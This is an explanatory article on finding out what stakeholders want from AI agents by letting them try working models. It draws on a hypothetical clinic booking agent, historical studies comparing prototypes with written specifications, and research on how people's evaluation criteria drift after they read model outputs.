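# Eliciting what stakeholders want from AI agents by letting them try the models

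## What does it mean to find out what people want by letting them try a model?

Requirements elicitation is the part of software development in which developers find out what a system has to do. They mostly do this by interviewing people, watching them work and writing down what they learn. In hands-on probing, developers instead let the people who will use a model or be affected by it try a working version, and record what they ask for, object to and break. Software teams have long done something similar with prototypes, which are early working or mock versions of a program built for people to react to. The approach has become easy with AI, since a page of instructions is often enough to turn a general-purpose language model into a rough version of the assistant somebody has in mind.

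An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking several steps on its own, using tools or software. For example, an agent might look up an order, email the supplier and file the reply, whereas a chatbot would only draft the email. A stakeholder is anyone who will use, pay for, supervise or be affected by such a system. The definition in Glinz's *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (2025) is about as broad, and *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the IEEE Computer Society's guide to software engineering, also includes people who stand to lose if the project succeeds.

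A requirement is a statement of what a system must do, what it must not do, or how well it must do something. In Glinz's glossary, the word can mean a need perceived by a stakeholder, a property the system must have, or the written record of either. Most problems arise in getting from the need to the written record. That record is the specification document, which describes the system's intended behaviour. It may be a traditional requirements document, a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a language model), or the rules an AI company publishes for its model. Glinz calls such a document complete to the degree that it contains all *known* relevant requirements, so a complete document can still miss an unknown requirement that causes problems in the first week of use.

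A hands-on session can reveal both requirements (what people want) and failure modes (ways the system goes wrong). A developer can confirm a requirement by asking the participants again whether they want it, and a failure mode by running the system again to see whether the failure recurs.

### Domain experts and lay users

Most people in these sessions are non-experts, meaning they have no training in building or testing AI. Some of them are domain experts, professionals in the field where the system will be used, such as therapists or lawyers. Others are lay users, who have no professional training in that field or in AI. Evidence about one group may not apply to the other.

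*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compares the criteria people wrote before and after reading models' answers. The participants were five registered dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten people who had at some point received dietary advice or help with mathematics. Each participant read three prompts from the relevant field and wrote down criteria for a good answer. They then read three language model answers to each prompt and revised or added to their criteria.

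For a prompt about breakfast cereals, one dietitian wanted less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% each for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. For a patient with Crohn's disease, a dietitian specified a fluid target calculated from body weight, while a lay user asked for a basic definition of the illness. The lay users cared more than the dietitians about layout, plain language and whether they could afford the food. The two groups may notice different faults, since a lay user could hardly have spotted a wrong fluid target and a dietitian might miss that an answer is hard to read.

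The experts and lay users also differed in when they wrote their criteria. The experts often wrote their most knowledgeable ones straight after reading the prompt, before seeing any output. After seeing the answers, experts tended to add criteria in response to errors, and lay users in response to gaps. People's standards also shifted for other reasons as they read, a change researchers call criteria drift. With ten people in each group, this is a qualitative result, but it suggests that experts can state a fair amount of their professional knowledge if asked, without trying a model first.

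### A receptionist tries a booking agent

Suppose a clinic wants an agent to handle its appointments, and the practice manager writes a one-paragraph specification. The agent should answer patients who write in, find a free slot with the doctor they ask for, and book, move or cancel appointments on request. It should confirm every change by text message, give no medical advice, and hand over to reception whenever a patient asks for a human. The manager rereads the paragraph and can't think of anything to add.

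A receptionist who has worked at the clinic for eleven years then tries the agent for half an hour on a copy of the calendar, writing as various patients she knows. In one message, she writes as a patient who always comes with an interpreter, and she mentions the interpreter. The agent gives him an ordinary ten-minute slot. She would have given him twenty minutes, as she always does, but she had never thought of this as a rule. The clinic now knows that the paragraph should have included a requirement to give patients with an interpreter a double slot.

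Next she asks to move a Tuesday appointment to Thursday. The agent cancels the Tuesday slot, searches Thursday, finds it full and reports that it cannot help. This failure mode leaves the patient with no appointment. The manager had asked for an agent that moves appointments and had no reason to think about the order of the steps, because no receptionist would give up the old slot before securing a new one.

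Near the end, the agent happens to close one confirmation with a line about where to park. The receptionist likes it and notes that every confirmation should include parking directions. She might have asked for bus directions if the agent had mentioned the bus stop instead, and probably for nothing if it had mentioned neither.

Her notes now contain three lines that look similar. The interpreter rule existed before she tried the model. The lost appointment is a fact about the software, regardless of what she wants. The parking line is harder to classify. Patients may welcome it, or she may have written it only because one reply happened to mention parking. That would be an example of anchoring, in which something seen first influences later judgements.

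### Why documents leave things out

The interpreter rule is an example of tacit knowledge, which is what people know how to do or judge but cannot readily put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) makes a distinction that the term tends to blur, between information that experts omit because they consider it common sense and knowledge that they cannot consciously reflect on. A good interviewer can probably draw out the common sense by asking about things that seem obvious. The other knowledge may emerge only when the expert watches a person or a model do the job wrong.

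Tacit knowledge is a well-known problem, but it is less clear how often it harms real projects. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), an interview study at 12 companies, found that tacit knowledge was one of the difficulties practitioners face, but none of the comparable studies it reviewed had identified this difficulty. Its absence from those studies is weak evidence either way, because practitioners can only report tacit knowledge that eventually came to light.

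More direct evidence comes from *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 26 software students and professionals each wrote five requirements for a new programming environment, a kind of tool they use all the time. GPT-4o then rewrote each requirement, using what the participant had reported about their work experience and background. In 43% of the 130 cases, participants judged that the rewrite had added something they considered important but had not stated. They found factual or logical errors in only 5%.

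So even articulate people writing about a familiar tool leave out things they care about. But nobody in this study tried a working version of anything. Rewriting alone revealed the gaps, which is evidence that a hands-on session isn't the only way to find them. The 43% figure also depends on the participants' own judgement, and they knew that an AI was involved. Some may have agreed to a sensible suggestion they had never had in mind.

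Leaving a requirement out of a prompt does no harm if the model meets it anyway. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often that happens. They call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. One of their examples is a travel adviser whose prompt covers tone, personal preferences and a ban on handling bookings, but not visas or bad weather.

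Researchers collected 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, left different ones out of the prompt, and checked the output of three models. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations. The double slot for interpreters is a conditional requirement.

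These models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest of the three guessed more requirements than the weakest, so current models would presumably score higher. The weakness on conditional requirements may last longer, because a better model can infer what most clinics want, but somebody has to supply the habits of a particular clinic. When Yang and colleagues moved the same prompts to newer versions of a model, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Developers could not solve this just by stating every requirement, because accuracy could fall by 19% as the list in the prompt grew longer.

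Tacit knowledge exists before the session, but often people have not yet worked out what they want. The best-known phrase for this comes from the software engineer Barry Boehm. *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (Boehm, 1988) describes users who cannot say what they want and can only promise the developer, "I'll know it when I see it." By 2000 the phrase had an acronym, IKIWISI. *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change* (Boehm, 2000) lists it among the developments that had disrupted the old practice of setting requirements before design, cost estimates and programming.

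Boehm considered a full written specification the most effective way to build secure operating systems and compilers, which translate program code into instructions a machine can run. It worked badly for interactive programs aimed at end users, where teams wrote elaborate specifications of interfaces they poorly understood and then built large quantities of unusable code.

A booking agent has both kinds of requirement. Anyone can write down in advance that two patients must never share a slot. How much the agent should ask before it books, or how it should answer a plainly frightened patient, is closer to the kind of requirement Boehm's users said they would know when they saw it.

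### Finding a wish or making one

A user who says "I'll know it when I see it" may later recognise something she wanted all along, or she may start to want it only when she sees it. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviewed about two decades of psychological experiments and concluded that people often construct their preferences while somebody is eliciting them.

The best-known demonstration took place in a Las Vegas casino, where Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets gain 9 chips on average. When people chose between them, they split about evenly. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they put a higher price on the long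 shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

If people had a fixed ranking of the bets, they would have ranked them the same way whether they were choosing between them or pricing them. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding with better controls and real incentives, but the reversals persisted. Later experiments did eliminate them, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which suggests that practice can make preferences more stable.

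Slovic applies the idea to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. An AI agent fits that description well in a clinic that has never had one, but the interpreter rule is familiar to someone who has worked at the front desk for eleven years. One session can therefore reveal some wishes the person already had and create others, and the person may not notice the difference.

A wish that first forms during the session can still be a good one. Glinz expressly allows elicitation to include creating requirements, and people who had never seen a parking note in a confirmation could hardly have asked for one. The danger is that people will form the wish from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones, as Lichtenstein and Slovic warn in their later book of the same title. In a hands-on session, the main cue is how the model happened to behave.

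### What a fair test would compare

A fair test of whether the half-hour session was worthwhile for the clinic would compare what the same people produce with and without a working model, scoring it on the requirements that later prove to matter. The receptionist's opinion of the session isn't enough to settle the question. Neither is the number of lines in her notes, because that would count the parking directions as equal in importance to the lost appointment.

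Testing the same people with both a written description and a working model is awkward, because they remember the first session during the second. One way around this is to have each person work on two similar agents, such as one for appointments and one for repeat prescriptions. Half the group gets only a written description of the first agent and a working model of the second, and the other half gets the reverse. Both conditions need equal time and equal help from the researcher, since otherwise a difference in results could come from the extra help rather than the model.

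Scoring has to wait until the agents have been in use for some months. Counting complaints will not be enough, because a clinic that adopts the interpreter rule will never hear the complaints the rule prevented. The clinic would also have to count how often the rule applied and estimate what would have gone wrong without it. A wish that nobody would miss if it were dropped should count against the method that produced it. Failure modes need to be scored separately, by how often they recur and how much damage they do.

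Szymanski and colleagues came fairly close to the comparison, since they had the same people write criteria before and after seeing output. But everyone spent about ten minutes on the prompt first and then another fifteen on the answers, so some of the later criteria might have come from a second look at the prompt alone. The participants also read prepared answers and could not ask a model their own questions, and the researchers did not follow up on which criteria mattered in use.

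Yang and colleagues offer a quicker way to make a list to score against. They used a language model to gather candidate requirements from existing prompts, from brainstorming about likely failures and from errors in actual output. Three people then picked the requirements they found important, and any that at least one person picked stayed on the list. The list records what people expect to matter, so the parking directions might well have been picked.

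## Did prototypes beat written specifications in ordinary software?

Developers were letting people try early versions of software decades before language models existed, so there is a long record of what prototypes reveal that written specifications miss. Some of the earliest projects were in Scandinavia, where trade unions wanted a say in the computer systems employers were introducing. These projects gave rise to participatory design, in which future users share in design decisions.

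Ehn's *Scandinavian Design* describes a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, Sweden, where the State Railways planned in the mid-1970s to introduce a planning system called ISA-KLAR. Management's project groups interviewed the repair workers about their jobs and split the answers into tiny steps. The computer then generated instructions, for example to fetch two tools, go to the carriage, crawl into position and remove a cotter pin. The union set up its own group of 14 people, who reported that tools and spare parts were not always there when workers needed them and that engine work came at an uneven rate. They wanted management to fix these problems before anyone discussed timing the work by computer, but management's groups never put the subject on their agenda.

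The workers could explain what was wrong without a prototype, but the people writing the specification were asking about something else.

### A cardboard printer for newspaper workers

UTOPIA, a project that began in 1981, dealt with knowledge that was harder to put into words. Five members of the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union worked with researchers in Stockholm and Aarhus on computer tools for laying out newspaper pages and processing images. Typographers still did much of this by hand, cutting columns of text with a knife and pasting them onto a page.

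The researchers began by interviewing the typographers and drawing diagrams of existing and future systems. Ehn (1992), in *Setting the Stage for Design as Action*, admits that this was "not very successful". The typographers could name their tools and say in what order they used them, but they could not explain in the same way how to handle the knife or what makes a page look balanced.

The team then built mock-ups. In *Co-operative Design*, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues list wooden mice, paper menus, a cardboard laser printer and sequences of colour slides that stood in for changing screens. A typographer could sit at a pretend workstation and make up a page. He could tell the designers that the screen should fit a full two-page spread, which he might also have said in an interview. But he could also show them what he meant by "cropping" a picture by doing it, and discover that he got a well-balanced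 page with one design and not with another.

The cardboard printer was an empty box with "desktop laser printer" written on it. In 1982 such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories, and the typographers had never heard of them. The box reminded them of the proof machine they had used in the days of lead type, and they could imagine having something like it again. Ehn, who developed the example with his colleague Kyng, says it was the designers' job to know about such possibilities and suggest them. The wish for a printer therefore came partly from the typographers' past work and partly from the designers' suggestion.

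It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the mock-ups. Ehn also credits joint visits to other workplaces and the considerable time designers and typographers spent learning about each other's work. No comparison team continued with interviews, and the people who reported the success had run the project. The project also produced a written requirements specification for a system that a Swedish manufacturer was developing. Several newspapers tested the system, but the manufacturer ran short of money and sold the rights before finishing it. The requirements from the mock-ups were never tested for long in everyday use.

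Ehn also reports that most users in these projects found design work boring and that some stopped taking part. He concedes that building on people's existing skills may hinder revolutionary designs, although he thinks few designs are revolutionary.

### Seven student teams build the same program

The best-known experiment took place at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1982. *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) compared seven teams of students who had ten weeks to build the same program. The program used COCOMO, a model Boehm had already published, to estimate how much time and effort a software project would take.

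Four teams presented a requirements specification in week 3 and a design specification in week 6. The other three wrote neither document and demonstrated a prototype in week 5. The course leaders gave feedback on the documents and prototypes, and at the end they rated each finished program from 0 to 10 on four qualities. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give the averages:

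| Average per team | Prototyping (3 teams) | Specifying (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort in person-hours | 325 | 584 |
| Lines of code | 2,064 | 3,391 |
| Ease of use | 4.67 | 3.25 |
| Ease of learning | 4.89 | 3.71 |
| Functionality | 4.78 | 6.08 |
| Robustness | 3.89 | 5.13 |

The prototyping teams used about 45% less effort and wrote about 40% less code. Their programs were easier to use and learn, but did less and crashed or lost data more readily. The four ratings add up to almost the same total for both groups, 18.17 and 18.23, so if the ratings are weighted equally, the prototyping teams achieved about the same quality with a little over half the effort.

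Some of that saving has other explanations. Three of the four specifying teams had three members, while two of the three prototyping teams had two, according to Kwan and Berry's *Specify First or Build First?*, a survey of studies comparing the two approaches. Measured per person, the gap in effort shrinks from about 45% to about 34%. The specifying teams also had two extra documents to write. And the prototyping teams were more experienced, averaging 53 months of programming and 18 months of Pascal, the language they used, compared with 36 and 7 for the specifying teams.

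The difference in code probably has more to do with the method. When somebody proposed a new feature, a specifying team would readily agree, since that only meant adding a sentence to the document. A prototyping team, which had a better idea of how much work features took, would promise to add it if there was time. This may be why the specified programs scored higher on functionality. It also suggests that people can add requirements to a document simply because they are easy to write down.

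The task suited prototypes because the teams mainly had to decide what people would see and type. Boehm's book supplied the formulas for the cost calculations, which took up 7% or less of the code. The user interface took up 67% of the code in the programs built from specifications and 74% in the prototyped ones.

For elicitation, the bigger problem is that nobody counted the requirements each method uncovered. The course leaders, who did the rating, also commented on the prototypes, so the feedback didn't come from a separate group of customers with their own needs. The experiment is good evidence that building something early changes what programmers produce, but much weaker evidence about whether trying a prototype helps a customer work out what to ask for.

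Berry and Wing (1984), in *Specifying and Prototyping*, suggest that written specifications and prototypes may both succeed because either one makes the final program the team's second careful pass through the problem. If so, a team that wrote a good specification and a team that built a rough prototype would both do better than a team that went straight to the final code, but the Los Angeles experiment had no such team.

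### Using both

Boehm and colleagues recommended mixing the two methods for most large projects and many small ones. In 1990, Mathiassen and colleagues tried this at Aalborg University in Denmark, where five students in two teams built the same cost-estimation program. The teams followed Boehm's spiral model, in which a team repeatedly identifies the most serious risk and then writes a document or builds a prototype to address it.

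The mixed programs averaged 7.17 for functionality, 7.84 for robustness, 7.00 for ease of use and 6.00 for ease of learning. All four scores were higher than those of both groups in Los Angeles, and the biggest gain over the prototyping teams was in robustness, their weakest point. But the Danish teams spent an average of 743 hours, more than twice as long as the prototyping teams, and also had better computers, had fewer competing courses and had helped to design the experiment. Two of the three people who rated the programs were the students' supervisors.

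Mathiassen and colleagues accept that these differences make the absolute scores hard to compare. They put more weight on how evenly the scores were spread across the four qualities, which was fairly even. With only two teams, this is at most weak evidence that a project can get the usability that comes from prototyping and keep the robustness that comes from written specifications.

### What happened in companies

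Studies of real companies avoid the artificial setting of a course, but they don't control who uses which method. Kwan and Berry summarise two of them. In the earlier one, MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti collected data on 29 products from 17 companies that made internet software in the 1990s. They asked how much of each product's functionality was ready when customers first saw a prototype, and had 14 industry observers judge the finished product against similar ones. Products that got market feedback earlier tended to be better. Early feedback, effort spent on the software's overall architecture, and the developers' experience of earlier product generations together accounted for 54.2% of the variation in quality.

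The later study, by MacCormack, Kemerer, Cusumano and Crandall, covered 29 projects submitted in 2000 and 2001. Projects with early prototypes produced more code per day, and their customers reported fewer defects in the first year. Projects with a more complete requirements specification were also more productive, but that link disappeared once the researchers took other practices into account. Kwan and Berry complain that the researchers do not explain their statistics well enough for anyone to check them.

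Early prototyping was followed by fewer defects, which seems to conflict with the poor robustness scores in Los Angeles. A likely reason is that students had to hand in whatever they had after ten weeks, while a company can keep testing long after the first prototype. The defect measure is more relevant to elicitation, since customers may well report a missing requirement as a defect. But a capable team may both show its work early and write better software, so neither study proves that early feedback caused the improvement. The earlier study also relied on companies to remember how complete a product had been at each stage.

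### The case for writing things down

Supporters of written specifications also have industry figures. An analysis of 25 NASA projects, including the Hubble Space Telescope and Voyager, compared the share of development cost spent on the initial study phase with each project's budget overrun. At the extremes, a project that spent about 4% on study could overrun by as much as 165%, and one that spent 23% by as little as 20%.

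Kwan and Berry offer two explanations, and suspect that both apply. Longer study may reveal expensive mistakes in the requirements before anyone builds on them, or it may just produce a more realistic budget, which is harder to exceed. The figures are also hard to use as evidence for documents, because a study phase covers alternative solutions and their feasibility, which engineers can investigate with a prototype.

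A much smaller project shows more clearly how written requirements can help. Berry, the survey's second author, was the customer for a drawing program called WD-Pic, and he asked its developer, Lihua Ou, to write the requirements as a user's manual. She had planned to spend two months on the manual but spent nearly five and wrote eleven versions, and by then she thought she could no longer meet the schedule. Programming then took 1.7 months instead of the expected four. She finished within the original ten months and had time to produce an unplanned Windows version.

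Berry had already used prototypes of the program by earlier students, so he knew unusually well what he wanted. Some of the revisions were still extensive, which Kwan and Berry took as a sign of large misunderstandings between Berry and Ou. Berry may have learned what he wanted from the prototypes, but Ou still had to learn it from him, and she did so through the manual. The case involved only one customer and one developer, so it can't show how often this would work.

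Writing a specification can also make people ask about situations they would otherwise overlook. At British Aerospace, two teams worked separately on a gateway that decides whether to send a message along a secure or an insecure line. One team used conventional methods, while the other also described at least the security functions in a formal language, a mathematical notation that leaves little room for ambiguity. The conventional team asked the customer about 40 questions and the formal team about 60. The formal team asked about 19 questions about data, against four from the conventional team, and roughly eight about exceptional conditions, against three. A question about exceptional conditions might bring out something like the interpreter rule at the clinic. The formal method took about 25% more effort, and nobody published a follow-up to show whether the extra effort was worthwhile.

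Even a careful specification leaves errors that appear only when the system runs. For a Ministry of Defence system that tells crews when helicopters can safely operate from a ship, engineers wrote the requirements in a formal language and proved that they were consistent. That work exposed 16% of all the faults they eventually found. Tests of the complete system exposed another 21.5%, and most of those came from mistakes in the requirements rather than the programming. Proving that the requirements were consistent could not show that they described what the ship needed.

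### Where new requirements come from

Unlike these projects, Ferrari, Spoletini and Debnath (2022), in *How Do Requirements Evolve During Elicitation?*, traced individual requirements back to their origin, for a system to run a summer camp. They recruited 58 graduate students to act as analysts, who draw up requirements, and analysed the work of 30. One of the researchers played the customer after studying about 50 user stories, which are one-sentence requirements written from a particular user's point of view.

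Each analyst interviewed the customer for 15 minutes, spent two weeks on the results and then interviewed him again, with the option of showing him a rough graphical prototype. The analyst then wrote 50 to 60 user stories. On average, 30% to 38% of these matched something in the customer's original list, 54% to 62% added new content to a topic on the list, and 12% to 20% introduced a new topic. More than half the analysts added requirements about security or privacy, which the customer had not mentioned. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that analysts and customers create requirements together, and that "elicitation" is a slightly misleading word for the process.

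Next, the analysts tried at least five related apps, read their reviews and each wrote 20 more stories. Between 28% and 42% of these, or roughly six to eight per analyst, fell under topics that the same analyst had not covered in the stories written after the interviews.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to counting what people gain by trying a working product, but its count is probably too high. The analysts had to produce 20 additional stories whether or not they had 20 good ideas, and the instructions told them to imagine a product for a wider market. A story counted as new if its topic was new to that analyst, even if the customer's original list had included it. The study also had no comparison group that spent the same time thinking again without apps. Only the analysts tried the apps, and the customer never said whether he wanted what they found.

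Some of the examples suggest that the customer might not have wanted the features analysts proposed. He needed software for a summer camp that would register children, schedule staff and keep parents informed. After browsing the app stores, analysts proposed letting camping enthusiasts review campsites they had visited and helping drivers find places to camp along a road trip. These features are reasonable for a camping app but have little to do with running a summer camp. *Strategies, Benefits and Challenges of App Store-inspired Requirements Elicitation* (2023), a qualitative experiment with 58 analysts, concluded that using app stores in this way requires specific guidelines and procedures.

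### When the prototype is the product's own model

The experiment in Los Angeles assigned each team either to write specifications or to build a prototype. A clinic that wants a booking agent can hardly separate the two, because the manager's paragraph of instructions is a specification and, once a developer gives it to a language model, also a prototype. The 45% saving in effort therefore doesn't apply to AI. The remaining effort is the time of the receptionist and whoever watches her try the agent. Ehn's experience suggests that she may be less willing to give that time if the sessions are dull or nobody acts on what she finds.

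The UTOPIA mock-ups apply better to AI agents, with one large difference. The cardboard printer did nothing, so the typographers had to draw on their own experience to imagine how it would behave. This could remind them of a need. A booking agent actually runs, so it can reveal failures that no mock-up would. But it can also suggest ideas to people, much as the apps did for the analysts, and designers who have seen one example are known to fixate on it.

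Failures in a prototype are also a better guide to the finished product than they used to be. Developers often threw a prototype away and wrote the real program from scratch, so a crash in the prototype was little reason to expect one in the product. If the clinic's finished agent runs on the model that the receptionist tried, with much the same instructions, patients will probably run into the lost-appointment problem too. This is true only while the clinic keeps the same version of the model, since Yang and colleagues found that updates could change how well a model met unstated requirements.

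Putting the prototype straight into service is risky, though the same continuity makes it tempting. The prototyped programs in Los Angeles had poor robustness, and a model that handles half an hour of ordinary requests well may still fail on rare ones. Like the Aalborg teams, a clinic could combine a written specification with a prototype. It could write down the rules it already knows, including what should happen in exceptional cases, and let the receptionist try the agent to find out what the rules leave out. When she discovers the double slot for interpreters, somebody has to add it to the written instructions, or the next version of the agent may book ten minutes again.

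## How do people's standards change once they see what a model produces?

The receptionist gave double slots to patients with an interpreter long before she tried the booking agent, but other standards change while a person is reading a model's output. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this change "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after watching developers use a tool called EvalGen.

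EvalGen helps developers set up automatic checks on a language model's output. GPT-4 suggests criteria, such as a word limit, based on the developer's prompt, and the developer edits the list. GPT-4 then writes several possible checks for each criterion, either as code or as a question for another language model. Meanwhile, the developer reads outputs one at a time and marks each as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those marks.

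The nine participants worked in industry and had experience building products with language models. They had up to 40 minutes with the tool. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. The prompt told it not to extract hashtags.

The participants faced what Shankar and colleagues call a "catch-22", because they needed criteria to grade the outputs but worked out their criteria by grading. Seven of them started with criteria and two with grading. One of those who started with grading noticed rules that were missing from the prompt, and one of those who started with criteria said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs first. But starting with grading didn't produce final criteria. People kept refining them as they graded more outputs,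 and some went back to change earlier grades.

### Adding a criterion and reinterpreting one

Five participants' criteria drifted in two ways. They wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them required the entities to be proper nouns and at first failed any output that included something else. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass an output if *most* of its entities were proper nouns.

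Hashtags caused a similar problem. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant did not want Nike in the output at all, while another wanted the company listed without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which only looked for the hash sign, so it matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. The first participant had worked out what they meant by the rule only after grading several outputs.

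Adding a criterion usually makes a standard stricter, but reinterpreting one can make the standard looser, as the proper-noun rule shows. It is hard to say whether that is an improvement, because the two participants may have realised that their first rule was too strict for the job, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. People can also change their minds without changing their grades. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

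Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria for outputs before judging some. They also doubt that more time would settle the criteria, which they compare to laws that new court cases keep testing. One participant remarked that people know a bad output when they see it. Boehm's users told their developers the same thing.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Nine developers spent less than an hour on one small task, so the study can't show whether drift slows after a day or a week. The participants had also glanced through the outputs before they chose any criteria. Researchers have to ask people for their criteria before showing them any outputs to find out how much they can specify in advance.

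### Dietitians and teachers, before and after

Szymanski and colleagues had ten domain experts and ten lay users write criteria from a prompt, then revise them after seeing three answers to it, one each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The nutrition half of the study used prompts about cereal, Crohn's disease and weight loss. The mathematics half used prompts about giving a pupil a hint, responding to a pupil's error and explaining quadratic equations. Five language models also wrote criteria from the prompt and revised them after receiving the same three answers.

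The researchers sorted the criteria into themes and gave an average for each. Added up, the averages per person or per model are:

| Group | Criteria from the prompt alone | Criteria added or revised after three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 22.4 | 25.6 |
| Lay users, nutrition | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Models, nutrition | 27.2 | 23.4 |
| Mathematics teachers | 14.4 | 17.4 |
| Lay users, mathematics | 13.4 | 14.4 |
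| Models, mathematics | 25.8 | 17.6 |

The experts wrote a little under half of their criteria before seeing any answer. The second column includes revisions of earlier criteria, so the share of ideas they had before seeing an answer was probably higher.

In their early criteria, the dietitians worked out acceptable calorie deficits for the weight-loss patient and wanted the model to ask about a person's dietary history and state of mind. Teachers wanted hints to name a particular strategy and feedback to identify the exact mistake, such as dividing instead of subtracting. Lay users asked for headings, pictures and steps they could follow.

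After reading the answers, the dietitians began to care about presentation too. From the prompt alone, none of them had written a criterion about readability, layout or encouragement. Afterwards they averaged 4.2 criteria on readability, 1.4 on layout and 0.8 on encouragement. The teachers went from no criteria on layout to an average of 1.8.

Many of these additions described something the answers already did. After seeing an answer that opened by calling the cereal a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that an answer should say "right away" whether a product is ideal. Another dietitian asked for a bulleted list of foods, and a teacher wanted feedback to affirm what a pupil had got right. Both had already seen answers that did this. The lay users had often asked for clear layout from the start, so the experts' lists became more like theirs.

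The language models' criteria followed the answers even more closely than people's did. They rarely went beyond what the answers contained and, unlike people's, did not cover what was missing or wrong. One model's criteria required the answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a measure of how fast foods raise blood sugar. A dietitian who read the same answers wanted the term left out. In mathematics, a model's criteria called for a breakdown of the next steps, while a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first hint.

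Participants wrote fewer criteria on some themes after seeing the model's answers. Dietitians went from an average of 2.6 criteria about follow-up questions to 0.6, and lay users in mathematics went from 2.0 to 0.2 on worked examples. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that concrete answers may have narrowed people's attention, but participants may simply have had no reason to write the same criterion twice, and the counts don't rule that out. The dietitians' new interest in presentation is harder to explain that way, since more than a quarter of their second-phase criteria fell under themes they hadn't covered in the first.

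The researchers could not tell how much people had changed their standards and how much they were just reacting to three particular answers. They compare the second possibility to overfitting, in which a machine learning model picks up the quirks of its training data and then does badly on new data.

### Discovery or adaptation

People's standards may drift because an output makes them notice a standard they already held but hadn't put into words, or because they fit their standards to whatever sample they happen to see. A developer should write a discovered criterion into the specification document, but one adapted to that sample may be useless or harmful with the next model.

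The best evidence that people discover standards, rather than pick them up from the model's answer, comes from the mistakes they corrected. When an answer on weight loss recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion ruling both out. She could hardly have picked up that standard from an answer that recommended the opposite. But she seems to have worded it too narrowly, to fit that one answer, because a different model might suggest another diet that she would dislike just as much.

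People may also hold a general standard but need examples to learn what it means in practice. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used data from 1,396 people who had said how much seven qualities mattered to them and then rated answers from 21 models. People who valued a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it, but they did not favour answers that scored higher on the text features used to measure it. Those features may have been poor measures, but the result is consistent with the case of a dietitian who has always valued clarity and needs to see a few answers before she can say what a clear one looks like.

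What people say they want in advance can be wrong as well as vague. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared people's stated preferences with their revealed ones. The correlation was only 0.11 among people who were comfortable with AI and −0.55 among those who were not, so the second group tended to prefer the opposite of what they said. How often people used AI made no significant difference.

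The clearest signs that people adapt their standards come from *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 15 practitioners at one company wrote criteria for an AI judge, which then assessed article summaries, an invitation to an office party and answers from a personnel chatbot. The participants ran 131 evaluations and could revise their criteria as often as they liked. When they scored outputs one at a time, the most common change, at 37%, was to make a definition more specific.

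Many criteria ended up suiting only one article. One participant's criterion for a good summary was that it described a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with the price and date. Ashktorab and colleagues saw this as a failure to generalise, but they did not try the criteria on new articles. Participants saw only one article at a time, so a narrow criterion was enough for the task they had been given.

Some participants also changed their expected verdict to match the AI judge's, often after reading its explanation. One said that the judge had applied the participant's own criterion more accurately than the participant had. That may well be true, and changing a mistaken verdict is sensible, but it also means that agreement between a person and a model can rise because the person changed their verdict.

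*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) suggests that examining outputs can reveal criteria people had missed. In its experiment, language models compared pairs of answers and used the differences to extend criteria that people had written. The additions covered evidence, practicality and the handling of uncertainty, which all matter well beyond the answers that prompted them. The models in Szymanski and colleagues' study produced few such criteria, perhaps because comparing two answers makes it easier to see what one lacks.

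The studies by Shankar and Szymanski used older models. Current models make fewer mistakes for people to correct, but their answers still contain plenty of lists and friendly remarks for people to copy. Adaptation may therefore account for more of the drift today than it did in 2024.

### How to tell them apart

An experiment could test whether people discover a standard or pick it up from the sample by giving different people different samples. Suppose half the dietitians read answers in bulleted lists and the other half read the same advice in paragraphs. If both groups asked for lists, that would be good evidence of discovery. If only the first group did, they probably got the idea from the sample. A third group should spend the same time rereading the prompt, since people come up with some criteria just by thinking for longer.

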